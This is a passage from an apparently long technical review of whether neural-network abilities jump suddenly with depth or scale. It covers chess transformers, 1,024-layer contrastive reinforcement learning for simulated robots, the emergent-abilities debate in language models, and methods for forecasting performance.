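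The 8-layer network scored 46 percent against Stockfish's weakest level and the 16-layer one scored 64 percent, a gain of about 130 rating points. In a later set of 5,000 games, with a different limit on Stockfish's search, the scores were 49.6 and 69.6 percent, a gain of about 147 points. Both networks made legal moves more than 99.5 percent of the time. Depth and size doubled together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and two networks are too few to establish a trend that a sudden jump would break.

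Karvonen's experiments show that test conditions can hide the benefit of size. When games began with 20 random moves, the two networks scored 15.7 and 16.7 percent, a difference of only 13 rating points. Karvonen suspected that after such strange openings the networks predicted the moves of weak players. To counter this, Karvonen took the average difference between a network's internal values in strong and weak players' games and added it during play. The scores rose to 31.3 and 43.2 percent, and the gap widened to about 90 points, which shows that the deeper network was already better at chess in these positions, though its original score barely reflected it.

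Karvonen also looked at which layers of each network represent the positions of the pieces. A simple classifier could read the board most accurately from the sixth layer of the 8-layer network, but in the 16-layer network it did not reach similar accuracy until the twelfth. The deeper network worked out the board over more layers, rather than finishing early and using the extra layers to choose a move.

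*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports a result that looks very much like a jump with depth. The researchers took a single 15-layer transformer from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and had it choose moves from the intermediate output of each layer. Its rating rose slowly from 609 after the first layer to 1,117 after the twelfth, then to 1,356, 1,670 and 2,268 after the last three.

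Those three layers added 1,151 points, more than twice as many as the eleven before them. But this doesn't mean that a network trained with 12 layers would be rated 1,117. Training rewards only the final output, so the early layers don't have to produce a usable move. A 12-layer network would very likely choose its move in its own last few layers. The last three layers added only 491 points when Sandmann and colleagues drew moves at random according to the network's probabilities, instead of always playing the most probable move.

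### Architecture in place of size

The *Chessformer* networks treat each of the 64 squares as a token and use the whole position to compute how much information each square should take from every other. A bishop's square can therefore receive information from the far end of a diagonal, while a general-purpose transformer has to learn such connections from a string of characters.

Monroe and colleagues used this design in three main sizes, all with 8 layers, to predict human players' moves. Accuracy was 55.4 percent with 5 million parameters, 56.6 percent with 23 million and 57.1 percent with 79 million. The gain per doubling of parameters fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points. Part of the slowdown probably comes from the task, since people are inconsistent and no network can predict all their moves. Increasing the network's size improved accuracy several times more for strong players'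 moves than for weak players' moves.

The best earlier network without search, Allie, has 355 million parameters and predicted 55.7 percent of moves correctly. The smallest of the three new networks came within 0.3 percentage points of it at one seventieth of the size. Allie reads a game as a list of moves, so this comparison tests the whole design at once. For a narrower test, Monroe and colleagues changed only how the network represents the relations between squares. A 3-million-parameter version with the new method matched a 4.6-million-parameter version with a standard method. At about 4 million parameters, the same change raised playing strength by 83 rating points. Adding the seven previous positions to the input raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, slightly more than enlarging the network from 5 to 23 million parameters did.

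Design seems to matter more at larger sizes, though the evidence is less clear. A 191-million-parameter Chessformer that chose moves in a single pass was rated 2,374, while an older convolutional network with 195 million parameters, playing the same way, was rated 2,096. That 278-point gap is larger than the 255-point gap between the 9-million and 270-million-parameter networks of Ruoss and colleagues in the same tournament. However, the Chessformer and the convolutional network, both Leela networks, came from separate training efforts, so design may not account for all of the difference between them.

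The Leela project's history shows how such changes could distort a chart of strength against size. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) lists four successive transformers. The second was 110 rating points stronger than the first despite having 82 million parameters instead of 92 million, thanks to a better way of relating squares and other changes that included three more layers. Nearly doubling the size between the third and fourth, while keeping 15 layers, added 91 points. A plot of the four networks by parameter count, with the design changes unmarked, would show a sharp drop in strength between 82 and 92 million parameters and a steep recovery by 106 million.

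## Reinforcement learning with up to 1,024 layers

The strongest recent claim that depth itself produces jumps comes from research on simulated robots. Networks trained to control such robots by reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, because most earlier attempts to add more had helped little or made performance worse. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested networks with up to 1,024 layers. It reports that performance jumped at "critical depths" rather than rising gradually, and that these depths ranged from 8 layers in one maze to 64 in another. According to d'Oleire Uquillas, in *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, the work won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

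### Learning which states lead to which

The main experiments cover ten tasks with three kinds of robot. An arm moves objects to a target, a four-legged "ant" finds its way through mazes, and a humanoid travels to a target in the open or in a maze. The humanoid is the hardest to control. Its networks receive 268 numbers describing its situation at every step, compared with 29 for the ant and 17 for the arm.

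Each robot gets a goal, such as a point in the maze, but no demonstrations and no reward for coming closer. It learns by a method called contrastive reinforcement learning, which uses three networks. The policy network takes the robot's state and the goal and chooses an action. One encoder turns a state $s$ and an action $a$ into a list of 64 numbers, $\phi(s,a)$. A second encoder turns a goal $g$ into another list of 64 numbers, $\psi(g)$. Training should make the two lists similar whenever the action tends to lead to the goal. It repeats four steps:

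1. In 512 parallel simulations, copies of the robot pursue goals using the current policy, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program picks a moment from a stored run and a state that the robot reached later in the same run. It treats this later state as the goal, whatever the robot was trying to reach. Even a failed attempt therefore provides an example of how to get somewhere.
3. The program mixes this state with states from other runs and adjusts the encoders so that they pick out the right one.
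4. The program adjusts the policy to choose actions whose list lies close to the list for the goal.

The third step scores each pairing by the distance between the two lists, $f(s,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(g) \rVert$. For example $i$ in a batch, usually of 512, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the encoders give to the right state among all the candidates, so the loss falls as the right state moves closer and the others move away. (The paper's formula for $f$ leaves out the minus sign, without which training would push matching pairs apart.)

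### Keeping deep networks trainable

Wang and colleagues used residual connections, as in AlphaGo Zero, to make such deep networks trainable. Each residual block has four fully connected layers, and a network's depth is the total number of layers in its blocks. All three networks normally have the same depth, so a 64-layer system has three networks of 16 blocks each.

After every layer, layer normalization rescales the results to a standard average and spread, which stops them from growing or shrinking across hundreds of layers. The results then pass through a smooth function called Swish instead of the usual rule that replaces negative values with zero. Very deep networks performed much worse without layer normalization, and they also performed worse with the usual rule. The sharp improvement beyond a critical depth appeared in networks with residual connections.

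### Scores from 4 to 64 layers

The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal. In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained five runs with different seeds at each depth and used 4 layers as the baseline.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 ± 33 | 762 ± 30 | 2.5 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 ± 1.3 | 649 ± 19 | 52 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 ± 20 | 441 ± 25 | 7.3 |
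| Arm Push Hard | 171 ± 11 | 410 ± 13 | 2.4 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 ± 8 | 387 ± 21 | 1.8 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 ± 4.1 | 286 ± 36 | 25 |
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 ± 4 | 219 ± 15 | 5.7 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 159 ± 33 | 50 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 ± 0.7 | 61 ± 18 | 63 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 59 ± 21 | 1,051 |

The gains are far too large to be luck, but some of them look larger than they are when expressed as ratios. The ratio of 1,051 comes from dividing by a score of almost zero, and the 64-layer humanoid in that maze spent only 6 percent of its time at the goal.

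Comparing only two networks per task can't show whether scores rise suddenly with depth, and Wang and colleagues report scores at intermediate depths for only three tasks. For the humanoid in the open, they report two sets of scores that disagree.

| Task | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 669 | 805 | 848 | 762 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 320 | 424 | 439 | 441 |
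| Humanoid, first set | 20 | 562 | 696 | 780 | 756 |
| Humanoid, second set | 13 | 80 | 454 | 636 | 680 |

On the arm task, networks with 4 layers already do fairly well, and each doubling helps less than the one before, until the last one lowers the score. Ant maze scores start lower but follow a similar curve. Wang and colleagues call 8 layers a critical depth in the maze, and going from 4 to 8 layers raised the score more than twice as much as all the later doublings combined. But 4 is the lowest depth tested, so we can't tell whether scores were flat at smaller depths before they rose.

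The humanoid results contain the clearest candidate for a jump, but it appears at different depths in the paper's two sets of scores. In the first set, the score rises 29-fold between 4 and 8 layers and then by only a quarter. In the second, the largest absolute gain comes between 8 and 16 layers, but the score grows about sixfold with each of the first two doublings of depth, so there is no jump on a ratio scale. The arm and ant scores are identical in both sets, so the two sets of humanoid scores probably come from separate training runs. Different batch sizes could explain the discrepancy. In another of the paper's experiments, larger batches barely improved the humanoid's score at 4 layers but improved it considerably at greater depths.

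The second set comes from a grid in which Wang and colleagues varied the depth of the policy and of the encoders separately. A 4-layer policy never scored above 32 on the humanoid task, however deep its encoders were, and 4-layer encoders never allowed a score above 22. Once both had at least 8 layers, the threshold moved around:

| Depth of the two encoders | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
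| Score with an 8-layer policy | 18 | 80 | 48 | 622 | 462 |
| Score with a 16-layer policy | 22 | 303 | 454 | 665 | 675 |

The humanoid has no single critical depth. With the shallower policy, the score stays low up to 16 encoder layers and then jumps by 574 points, while with the deeper policy it reaches 303 by 8 encoder layers and rises in smaller steps. Each score is an average of only three runs, so some of the jumps may come from one or two unusually good or bad seeds, as they did near the thresholds that Zhao and colleagues studied.

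The margins of error in the humanoid mazes suggest that seeds mattered there too. If they are standard errors over five runs, like the error bars in the paper's charts, a score of 59 ± 21 implies a standard deviation of about 47 between runs. Some 64-layer networks probably reached the goal in the big maze quite often, while others hardly ever reached it. Scores for each run would show whether depth improved all the networks or made success more likely.

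The tested depths are also too far apart to show whether performance in the humanoid U-Maze improves suddenly at 64 layers, where Wang and colleagues put the critical depth. They doubled the depth each time, so the next shallower network had 32 layers. Because each block has four layers, they could have tested seven depths in between. The improvement could have come in a single four-layer step or been spread over all eight.

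### How time at the goal can create a threshold

Time at the goal, like a win rate, can stay at zero while a robot improves. Suppose a robot walks to its goal and stays there, and its speed doubles each time the network's depth doubles. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and the score is the number of steps spent at the goal. The first network needs 2,000 steps to arrive and the second needs 1,000, so both score zero. The next three need 500, 250 and 125 steps, and score 500, 750 and 875. The ability would seem to appear suddenly at the third network, although speed had doubled at every stage.

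The last four of these imaginary scores look a lot like the first set of humanoid results. This doesn't prove that the humanoid simply got faster, and in videos, the 4-layer version falls over rather than walking slowly. But a measure such as the closest distance to the goal would show progress that doesn't change this score.

The apparent threshold also depends on the amount of training. In a further experiment with the humanoid, 32-layer networks reached a score of 200 after 54 million simulated steps and 16-layer networks after 64 million, while 4-layer networks never reached it. If training had ended at 60 million steps, the 16-layer networks would also have fallen short, and the threshold would have seemed to lie between 16 and 32 layers.

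### From falling over to vaulting walls

Wang and colleagues also argue that deeper networks behave in new ways. With 4 layers, the humanoid collapses or throws itself toward the target. They report that it first walks upright with 16 layers. In the U-Maze, where a wall stands between the humanoid and its goal, it struggles to get around the wall and falls with 64 layers. With 256 layers, it folds forward and launches itself over the wall, or sits on top and wriggles across.

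These behaviours differ in kind, and they would still differ if performance were measured with a smoother score. But they are selected examples, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many runs at each depth learned to walk or vault, which we would need to know to locate a threshold. If 16 layers are the minimum for walking upright, the 8-layer humanoids that spent 562 of 1,000 steps at the goal must have reached it some other way. The new behaviour and the jump in score would then have come at different depths.

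The evidence for jumps beyond 64 layers is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that performance in the U-Maze kept improving at 256 and 1,024 layers, but their chart shows no depths in between, so each step covers two doublings. The training runs were also only about a third as long as the main ones in that maze, so the deeper networks may have learned faster without being able to reach a higher final score. In the larger humanoid maze, where the deepest network had 512 layers, the chart's scale ends at about 8 steps out of 1,000, well below the 59 that 64 layers had reached with longer training.

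In the 1,024-layer system, the researchers used the full depth only for the two encoders and gave the policy 512 layers, because a deeper policy became unstable at the start of training. Training took 134 hours, compared with 17 for 64 layers and 3 for 4 layers.

All of these experiments took place in simulation, and The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* notes that the researchers did little testing under conditions unlike those in training. They did repeat the humanoid task with other versions of the physics software, where the robots learned more slowly but the deeper networks still did better.

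### Eight narrow layers against four wide ones

Adding layers also adds parameters, so the gains might have come from size rather than depth. Wang and colleagues tested this by widening 4-layer networks from 256 units per layer to as many as 2,048. Wider networks did better, but on all three tasks, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed the widest 4-layer network.

The paper says that the parameter count grows linearly with width and quadratically with depth, which is the wrong way round. A network with $D$ layers of width $w$ has about

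$$(D-1)\,w^2$$

weights, not counting those on its inputs and outputs. Four layers of 2,048 units have about 12.6 million such weights and eight layers of 256 have about 0.46 million, so the deeper network won with roughly one twenty-seventh as many.

This is better evidence that depth itself helps than anything from Go or chess, where the deeper networks were usually larger too or the results at a fixed size conflicted. The advantage of depth was greatest for the humanoid, though how large it was depends on whether the 8-layer score is nearer 562 or 80. The experiment compared widening with deepening only from a 4-layer starting point, so it doesn't show whether a 16-layer network would gain more from extra layers or from wider ones.

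### Better exploration or greater capacity

Depth might help a network learn more from the same experience, or explore better and so collect more useful experience.

What the encoders learn also suggests that deeper ones have greater capacity. In one ant maze, the robot has to start by moving away from its goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer encoders learned distances that mostly followed a straight line to the goal, through the wall, while the 64-layer encoders learned distances that followed the corridor. This could help explain sudden gains in score. The estimated distances may improve gradually with depth, but the robot turns around only when the way back looks shorter than the way through the wall, and until then it scores almost nothing. Wang and colleagues show the distances for only those two depths, so nobody knows how gradually they improved.

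Another test was whether the ant could combine short trips into longer ones. It trained only on goals up to 3 units away, then had to reach goals up to 6 units away. The 4-layer networks reached only the nearest test goal, at 4 units. The 16-layer networks had moderate success, and the 64-layer networks sometimes reached the farthest goal. Performance seems to improve steadily with depth, though three depths give only a rough picture.

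Wang and colleagues trained three networks together to separate the effects of capacity from those of exploration. One network, the collector, controlled the robot and recorded everything that happened. The other two, with 32 and 4 layers, learned only from those records, so both had identical data. The researchers ran the experiment on the humanoid, the Ant Big Maze and an arm task, once with a 32-layer collector and once with a 4-layer one.

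With the deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one on all three tasks. Both learned from the same data, so the difference must come from capacity. With the shallow collector, both learners did about equally badly, so the gains from depth require both good data and the capacity to learn from it.

A small difference in depth could grow into a large difference in score, because a network that learns slightly more from its experience reaches slightly more of the maze, which gives it better data for the next round. Suppose each round of training multiplies the amount of useful experience by 1.05 for one network and by 0.95 for another. After 50 rounds, the first has 11 times as much as it started with, and the second has 8 percent of what it started with. A depth that raised the factor from 0.95 to 1.05 would look like a critical depth, although the network's ability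 to learn had improved by only a tenth.

Nobody has directly tested whether the jumps come from feedback or from the networks themselves. Wang and colleagues used learners of only two depths, so their experiment can't show how capacity grows between those depths. Researchers could train learners of 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers on the same records from a deep collector. If the scores rose gradually with depth, feedback would be the likely cause of the jumps. If the scores still jumped, the cause would have to be in the networks themselves.

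Feedback could also explain why these results differ from the smooth curves that Jones found in Hex. Self-play has a feedback loop too, but a player always faces an opponent of its own strength and wins half its games, so even a very weak network learns something about winning. A humanoid that falls over at the start may never get past the wall, and so may never learn from succeeding.

### The same depths with other algorithms and fixed data

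On the humanoid task in the open, Wang and colleagues also trained 4-layer networks with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from a reward for being near the goal. SAC scored 330, while their own contrastive method scored about 20 with the same number of layers. Some functions provably need many layers or enormous width, but four layers are evidently enough to get a humanoid to its target and keep it there for a third of the time. The depth threshold on this task therefore applies to learning with the contrastive method, not to the skill itself.

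SAC did not improve with depth either. Its scores at 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers were 358, 256, 282 and 348. At every depth, it scored around 400 on the arm task and zero in the Ant Big Maze. Two related algorithms also gained little or nothing from depth on these tasks. One scored 168 on the humanoid with 4 layers and zero with more. Imitating the robot's own past successes was a partial exception. Its scores on the arm task rose unevenly from 72 at 4 layers to 223 at 64.

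SAC with an ordinary small network also did at least as well as the 64-layer contrastive system in both humanoid mazes. The abstract's claim that the deep networks outperform other methods holds for the other eight tasks. In the U-Maze, the contrastive method begins to work at 64 layers, but a much shallower network trained with SAC can already do the same task.

The results with other algorithms pose a problem for forecasters. Someone who had studied depth with SAC would have found no improvement and concluded, correctly for SAC, that more layers were useless. The large gains came from combining depth with a different method, and no one could have predicted them from SAC networks of any depth.

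The gains mostly disappeared when the robots could not collect new experience. With fixed recordings of behaviour, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced the contrastive method's success on two of three tasks and raised it slightly on the third. The researchers also tried keeping the policy at 4 or 8 layers or changing how the encoders' final layers were initialised, but the 4-layer baseline often still had the highest success rate.

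That fits the idea that feedback between exploration and learning produces the jumps, since fixed data allow no such feedback. It fits less well with the collector experiment, in which a deep learner benefited from data it had not gathered. The results may differ because a deep collector keeps supplying new and improving data, whereas a large network can overfit a fixed set. The fixed-data tests also used different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect.

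On fixed data, the effect of depth varied greatly between methods, even with the same kind of layers. A method that imitates recorded actions leading to a given goal improved without a sudden jump, from 47 percent success with 2 layers to 57 percent with 4 and 63 percent with 32. In another maze, plain imitation of a skilled robot reached 78 percent with 4 layers but fell to 35 percent with 8 and 9 percent with 16, so the ability was suddenly lost past a critical depth.

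### Two layers that match sixteen

The follow-up paper *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, August 2026) shows that changing the training problem can substitute for depth. It uses the same contrastive method but gives the encoder a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of a single action. The policy also chooses a whole chunk at a time. Benjamin Eysenbach and Michał Bortkiewicz, both from the earlier team, supervised the work with Marco Bagatella.

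Korniak and colleagues adopted the earlier design for deep networks and compared depths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, with chunks of three actions. On Ant Hardest Maze, chunks helped by a similar amount at every depth, and a 2-layer network with chunks performed about as well as a 16-layer network without them. Across 11 tasks with the usual 2-layer networks, chunks raised the average time at the goal by 111 percent.

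The likely reason is that three movements in a row reveal more about where a robot will end up than a single movement of one joint does. Korniak and colleagues tested this on recorded data from a robot arm by measuring how often the encoders picked the true later state out of a batch. Compared with using the current state alone, adding one action raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding 30 actions raised it by about 9.5. But the robot's success rate peaked with sequences of five actions and fell almost to zero with 30, because the policy could no longer select the right sequence at that length.

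They also transferred what the encoders had learned from chunks to an encoder that saw only one action, then used it to train an ordinary one-step policy. This policy still beat the standard method on three sets of recorded data, by roughly 30 to 100 percent for most of training. Part of the benefit therefore comes from better encoders, and Wang and colleagues also found signs that depth was improving the encoders.

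The result is limited evidence about critical depths. Ant Hardest Maze had the smallest gain from depth of all ten tasks, a factor of 1.8, and Wang and colleagues did not name a critical depth for it. On the humanoid task, networks with chunks did as well as or better than those without at every depth, and the advantage persisted as depth increased, so chunks did not make depth unnecessary. Korniak and colleagues did not vary depth in the humanoid U-Maze. If 16 layers were enough there with chunks, the largest critical depth that Wang and colleagues named would fall from 64 layers to 16 with the same robot and maze.

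## Language models and emergent abilities

The best-known reports of sudden gains concern language models, which learn to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of one. Their training loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation, but scores on particular tasks often rise much less evenly.

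*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain scale. Most of the tests gave the model a question, often preceded by a few worked examples, with no extra training for the task.

One task combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, and their scores rose sharply at that size. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion. The Word in Context task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50 percent. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the problem and proposed a different one.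 Google's PaLM, which has the same general kind of architecture and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

The PaLM result shows that a forecast based on models that fail at a task can be badly wrong, but it provides little evidence about how sudden the gain was. The next smaller PaLM model had 62 billion parameters, so the gain could have been spread over three doublings of size.

The thresholds also differ between model families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 rose well above chance at 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher at 280 billion and its later model Chinchilla at 70 billion. On 14 other tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. They also note that most developers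 had increased training computation roughly in proportion to model size, so performance curves look much the same plotted against either one and don't separate their effects.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer of $L$ tokens counts only if all are right, the score is roughly $p^L$. The table applies this formula to a ten-token answer for five hypothetical models, each making half as many token errors as the one before.

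| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% | |
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 10 points |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 24 points |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 25 points |
| 97.5% | 0.25 | 78% | 18 points |

The first model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. It would then seem to lack the ability, even though it gets most tokens right.

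The same reasoning explains why longer answers seem to need larger models. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the parameter count $N$, so that it equals $(c/N)^a$ for some positive constants $c$ and $a$. Then $p = e^{-(c/N)^a}$, and the model gets half of all answers entirely right when

$$L\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a} = \ln 2, \qquad N = c\left(\frac{L}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/a}$$

If $a$ were one half, doubling the length of the answer would quadruple the model size needed. Wei and colleagues list a similar pattern in GPT-3, which first handles three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion.

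Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs that had seemed to show a jump showed steady improvement. They also tested the models on many more questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers entirely right than it would have by chance.

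However, only four sizes of GPT-3 were publicly available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so ability could still have jumped between two of those sizes. The experiment is stronger evidence that the reported jumps were unreliable than that ability improved steadily with size.

They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many of the reported abilities. More than 92 percent of the jumps that Wei had listed there appeared under one of two scoring rules: an exact match with the right answer, or the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model's top choice was right. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those rules. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks using the probability the model gave each option, the jumps disappeared.

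Researchers could also produce apparent jumps deliberately by changing what counted as a success. A family of small image networks improved smoothly at recognising handwritten digits, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when success required classifying several digits in a row correctly.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' losses were already improving while their scores stayed near chance, but they could not use the losses to predict when the scores would rise sharply. They also pointed out that a lack of partial credit cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit.

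Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold, because a question counts as wrong until the model scores the right option above every other. But different questions should cross that threshold at different model sizes, so the average over hundreds of questions should rise gradually. A sharp rise requires many questions to cross at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

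Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, only that some of the reported ones came from how researchers had analysed the results. They also raised the problem of chance. With about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, some combinations will show a jump by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000.)

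### Attention patterns that appear suddenly

If scoring explained all the jumps, they would disappear whenever researchers measured the probability of a single correct token. Baherwani and colleagues measured this probability in Pythia, a family of small open language models whose developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. They tested four skills: copying a repeated sequence, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and naming the recipient in a sentence where one person gives another something.

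For each task, they looked for the first saved copy of the model that gave the correct next token the highest probability. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive copies. The timing of this jump varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. Larger models learned the skills earlier on average.

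Some early progress can still be hard to see on a plot of probability. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent is invisible on most charts, although it lowers the loss on that token by 2.3 nats. But the researchers also had evidence about what changed inside the models.

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, and a head's attention pattern determines how much information it passes to each token from the earlier ones. The researchers took the copy of the model saved just before a skill appeared and replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the next copy, changing nothing else. They did this for each head in turn, picked the 16 that helped most, and then replaced those patterns together. This produced most of the missing skill, while replacing fewer patterns had a weaker effect. In the copying task, the model needed both a head that had learned to attend to the previous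 token and one that had learned to attend to the token to be copied.

The earlier copy could therefore already do most of the computation the task required, but its heads were not yet drawing on the right tokens. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the example they were testing, so the experiment identifies the missing part only in hindsight and does not show how to predict when a model will acquire it.

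The researchers trained other small transformers on artificial tasks where the right attention pattern was known. In one task, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss on an output bit stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply, and in the case they examined closely, two attention heads settled on the right inputs at that moment. Loss is logarithmic, so this plateau can't come from plotting plain probabilities. When they nudged the heads toward the right inputs from the start, the networks learned smoothly and almost immediately.

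Here the ability appears suddenly during training, but this can also create a threshold in model size. Suppose four models, each twice the size of the last, need 400,000, 200,000, 100,000 and 50,000 steps to learn a skill. Pythia's training stops at 143,000 steps, so only the two larger models would learn it. With longer training, the threshold would move to a smaller model.

Questions in a task would also flip from unsolved to solved at different times. Different copying examples became solvable at different steps in the same run, and the important heads overlapped only partly between examples. A score averaged over many questions would therefore rise more gradually than the probability of a correct answer on any one of them.

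The best evidence that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes comes from these results and from the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which the runs fell into two clusters. The Pythia models were small and the skills were elementary, so it remains unclear whether more complex abilities appear in the same way.

### Loss as a predictor

Another reply to the scoring argument comes from comparing models by training loss instead of size. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text from the same source. Models with equal loss did equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, and this threshold also appeared with continuous scores.

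This helps explain why Chinchilla could pass MMLU at a quarter of Gopher's size. DeepMind used a similar amount of computation for both models but trained Chinchilla on far more text. If abilities depend on loss, the number of parameters at which they appear depends partly on how long developers train the model.

A developer can predict a large model's loss from smaller models, but Du and colleagues conclude that the performance of models with loss above a threshold can't be used to predict performance below it. The match between loss and ability held only for models with the same architecture, source of training text and way of splitting that text into tokens.

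Later research has had more success with measures closer to the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two examples from 2025. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted curves that convert a model's loss on one collection of text into its loss on another, and extrapolated them to about twenty times the training computation. The DataDecide project trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 scales. It scored the small models by the probability they gave to correct answers, which made results on several standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the larger models' computation. The project aimed to choose between training datasets, so the 80 percent figure refers to predicting which dataset will produce the better model, not how high that model will score.

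Continuous measures can also track something other than ability, as Neumann and Gros found with their board-game networks. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ranked seven weak models by their loss on correct solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines. The models had almost equal scores on the exam, and the ranking agreed with their true order slightly less than a random ranking would. The agreement was better on competition mathematics, but still weak.

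### Forecasts from models that score near zero

The main purpose of that study was to predict a large model's accuracy from small models that almost always fail. Van Adrichem and colleagues gradually made each test easier by showing the model the beginning of a correct solution, showing it the whole solution with some words hidden, or mixing its predictions with those of a helper model that could see the solution. Small models then scored well above zero, and their accuracy rose smoothly as the hints increased.

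The team fitted one formula to all the sizes and hint levels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; A_0 + (A_1 - A_0)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

$C$ is the logarithm of training computation (or of size), $H$ is the hint level, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. $F$ is the floor where accuracy stays before it starts to climb, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the ends of the S-curve. The fit determines these three numbers and the three $\beta$s. Since $C$ and $H$ appear as a sum, a stronger hint has the same effect as some amount of extra computation. Setting $H = 0$ gives a forecast for the original test. Jones did something similar in Hex, using smaller boards as the easier versions of the game.

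The clearest test used Delphi, a series of models from 447 million to 25 billion parameters, and school-level mathematics problems. Without hints, models trained with less than $10^{22}$ operations got at most about 2 percent right, while the largest, trained with $10^{23}$, got 25.9 percent. On an ordinary chart this looks like an emergent ability. The team predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points, using the helper model and only models trained with a thousandth of its computation or less. A standard curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints missed by 13 points, and adding models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

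The two simpler kinds of hint need no helper model, and they also worked on other model families. In one case, the standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would score almost 100 percent on competition mathematics. That model scored 12 percent, and the forecast from hints was off by 3 percentage points.

Chance differences between training runs also affected these forecasts. With the helper model, the forecasts for Delphi had an average error of 3.3 points when the team averaged several training runs at each level of computation, compared with 10.2 points when it used only one.

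These results weaken the claim that an ability can't be predicted when small models score near zero on it. But the models being forecast already existed. The team also had to know which ability to test and have correct solutions to the test problems, so the method can't be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to write a test for.

### Sixteen layers against twenty-four

All the comparisons so far in this section change depth and width together. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, varied them separately in 30 transformers. The table shows their networks with a width of 512, all trained on the same amount of text. Lower loss is better.

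| Layers | Parameters | Loss | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 million | 3.945 | |
| 4 | 64 million | 3.793 | −0.152 |
| 8 | 77 million | 3.543 | −0.250 |
| 12 | 90 million | 3.473 | −0.070 |
| 16 | 102 million | 3.435 | −0.038 |
| 24 | 127 million | 3.468 | +0.033 |
| 32 | 153 million | 3.441 | −0.027 |

The 24-layer network did worse than the 16-layer one despite having 25 percent more parameters. Fahim and Karim call the depth at which extra layers begin to hurt the "critical depth", which is nearly the opposite of the minimum depth a network needs to work. They argue that the corrections used in training weaken as they pass back through the layers, so the earliest layers of a deep network learn too little.

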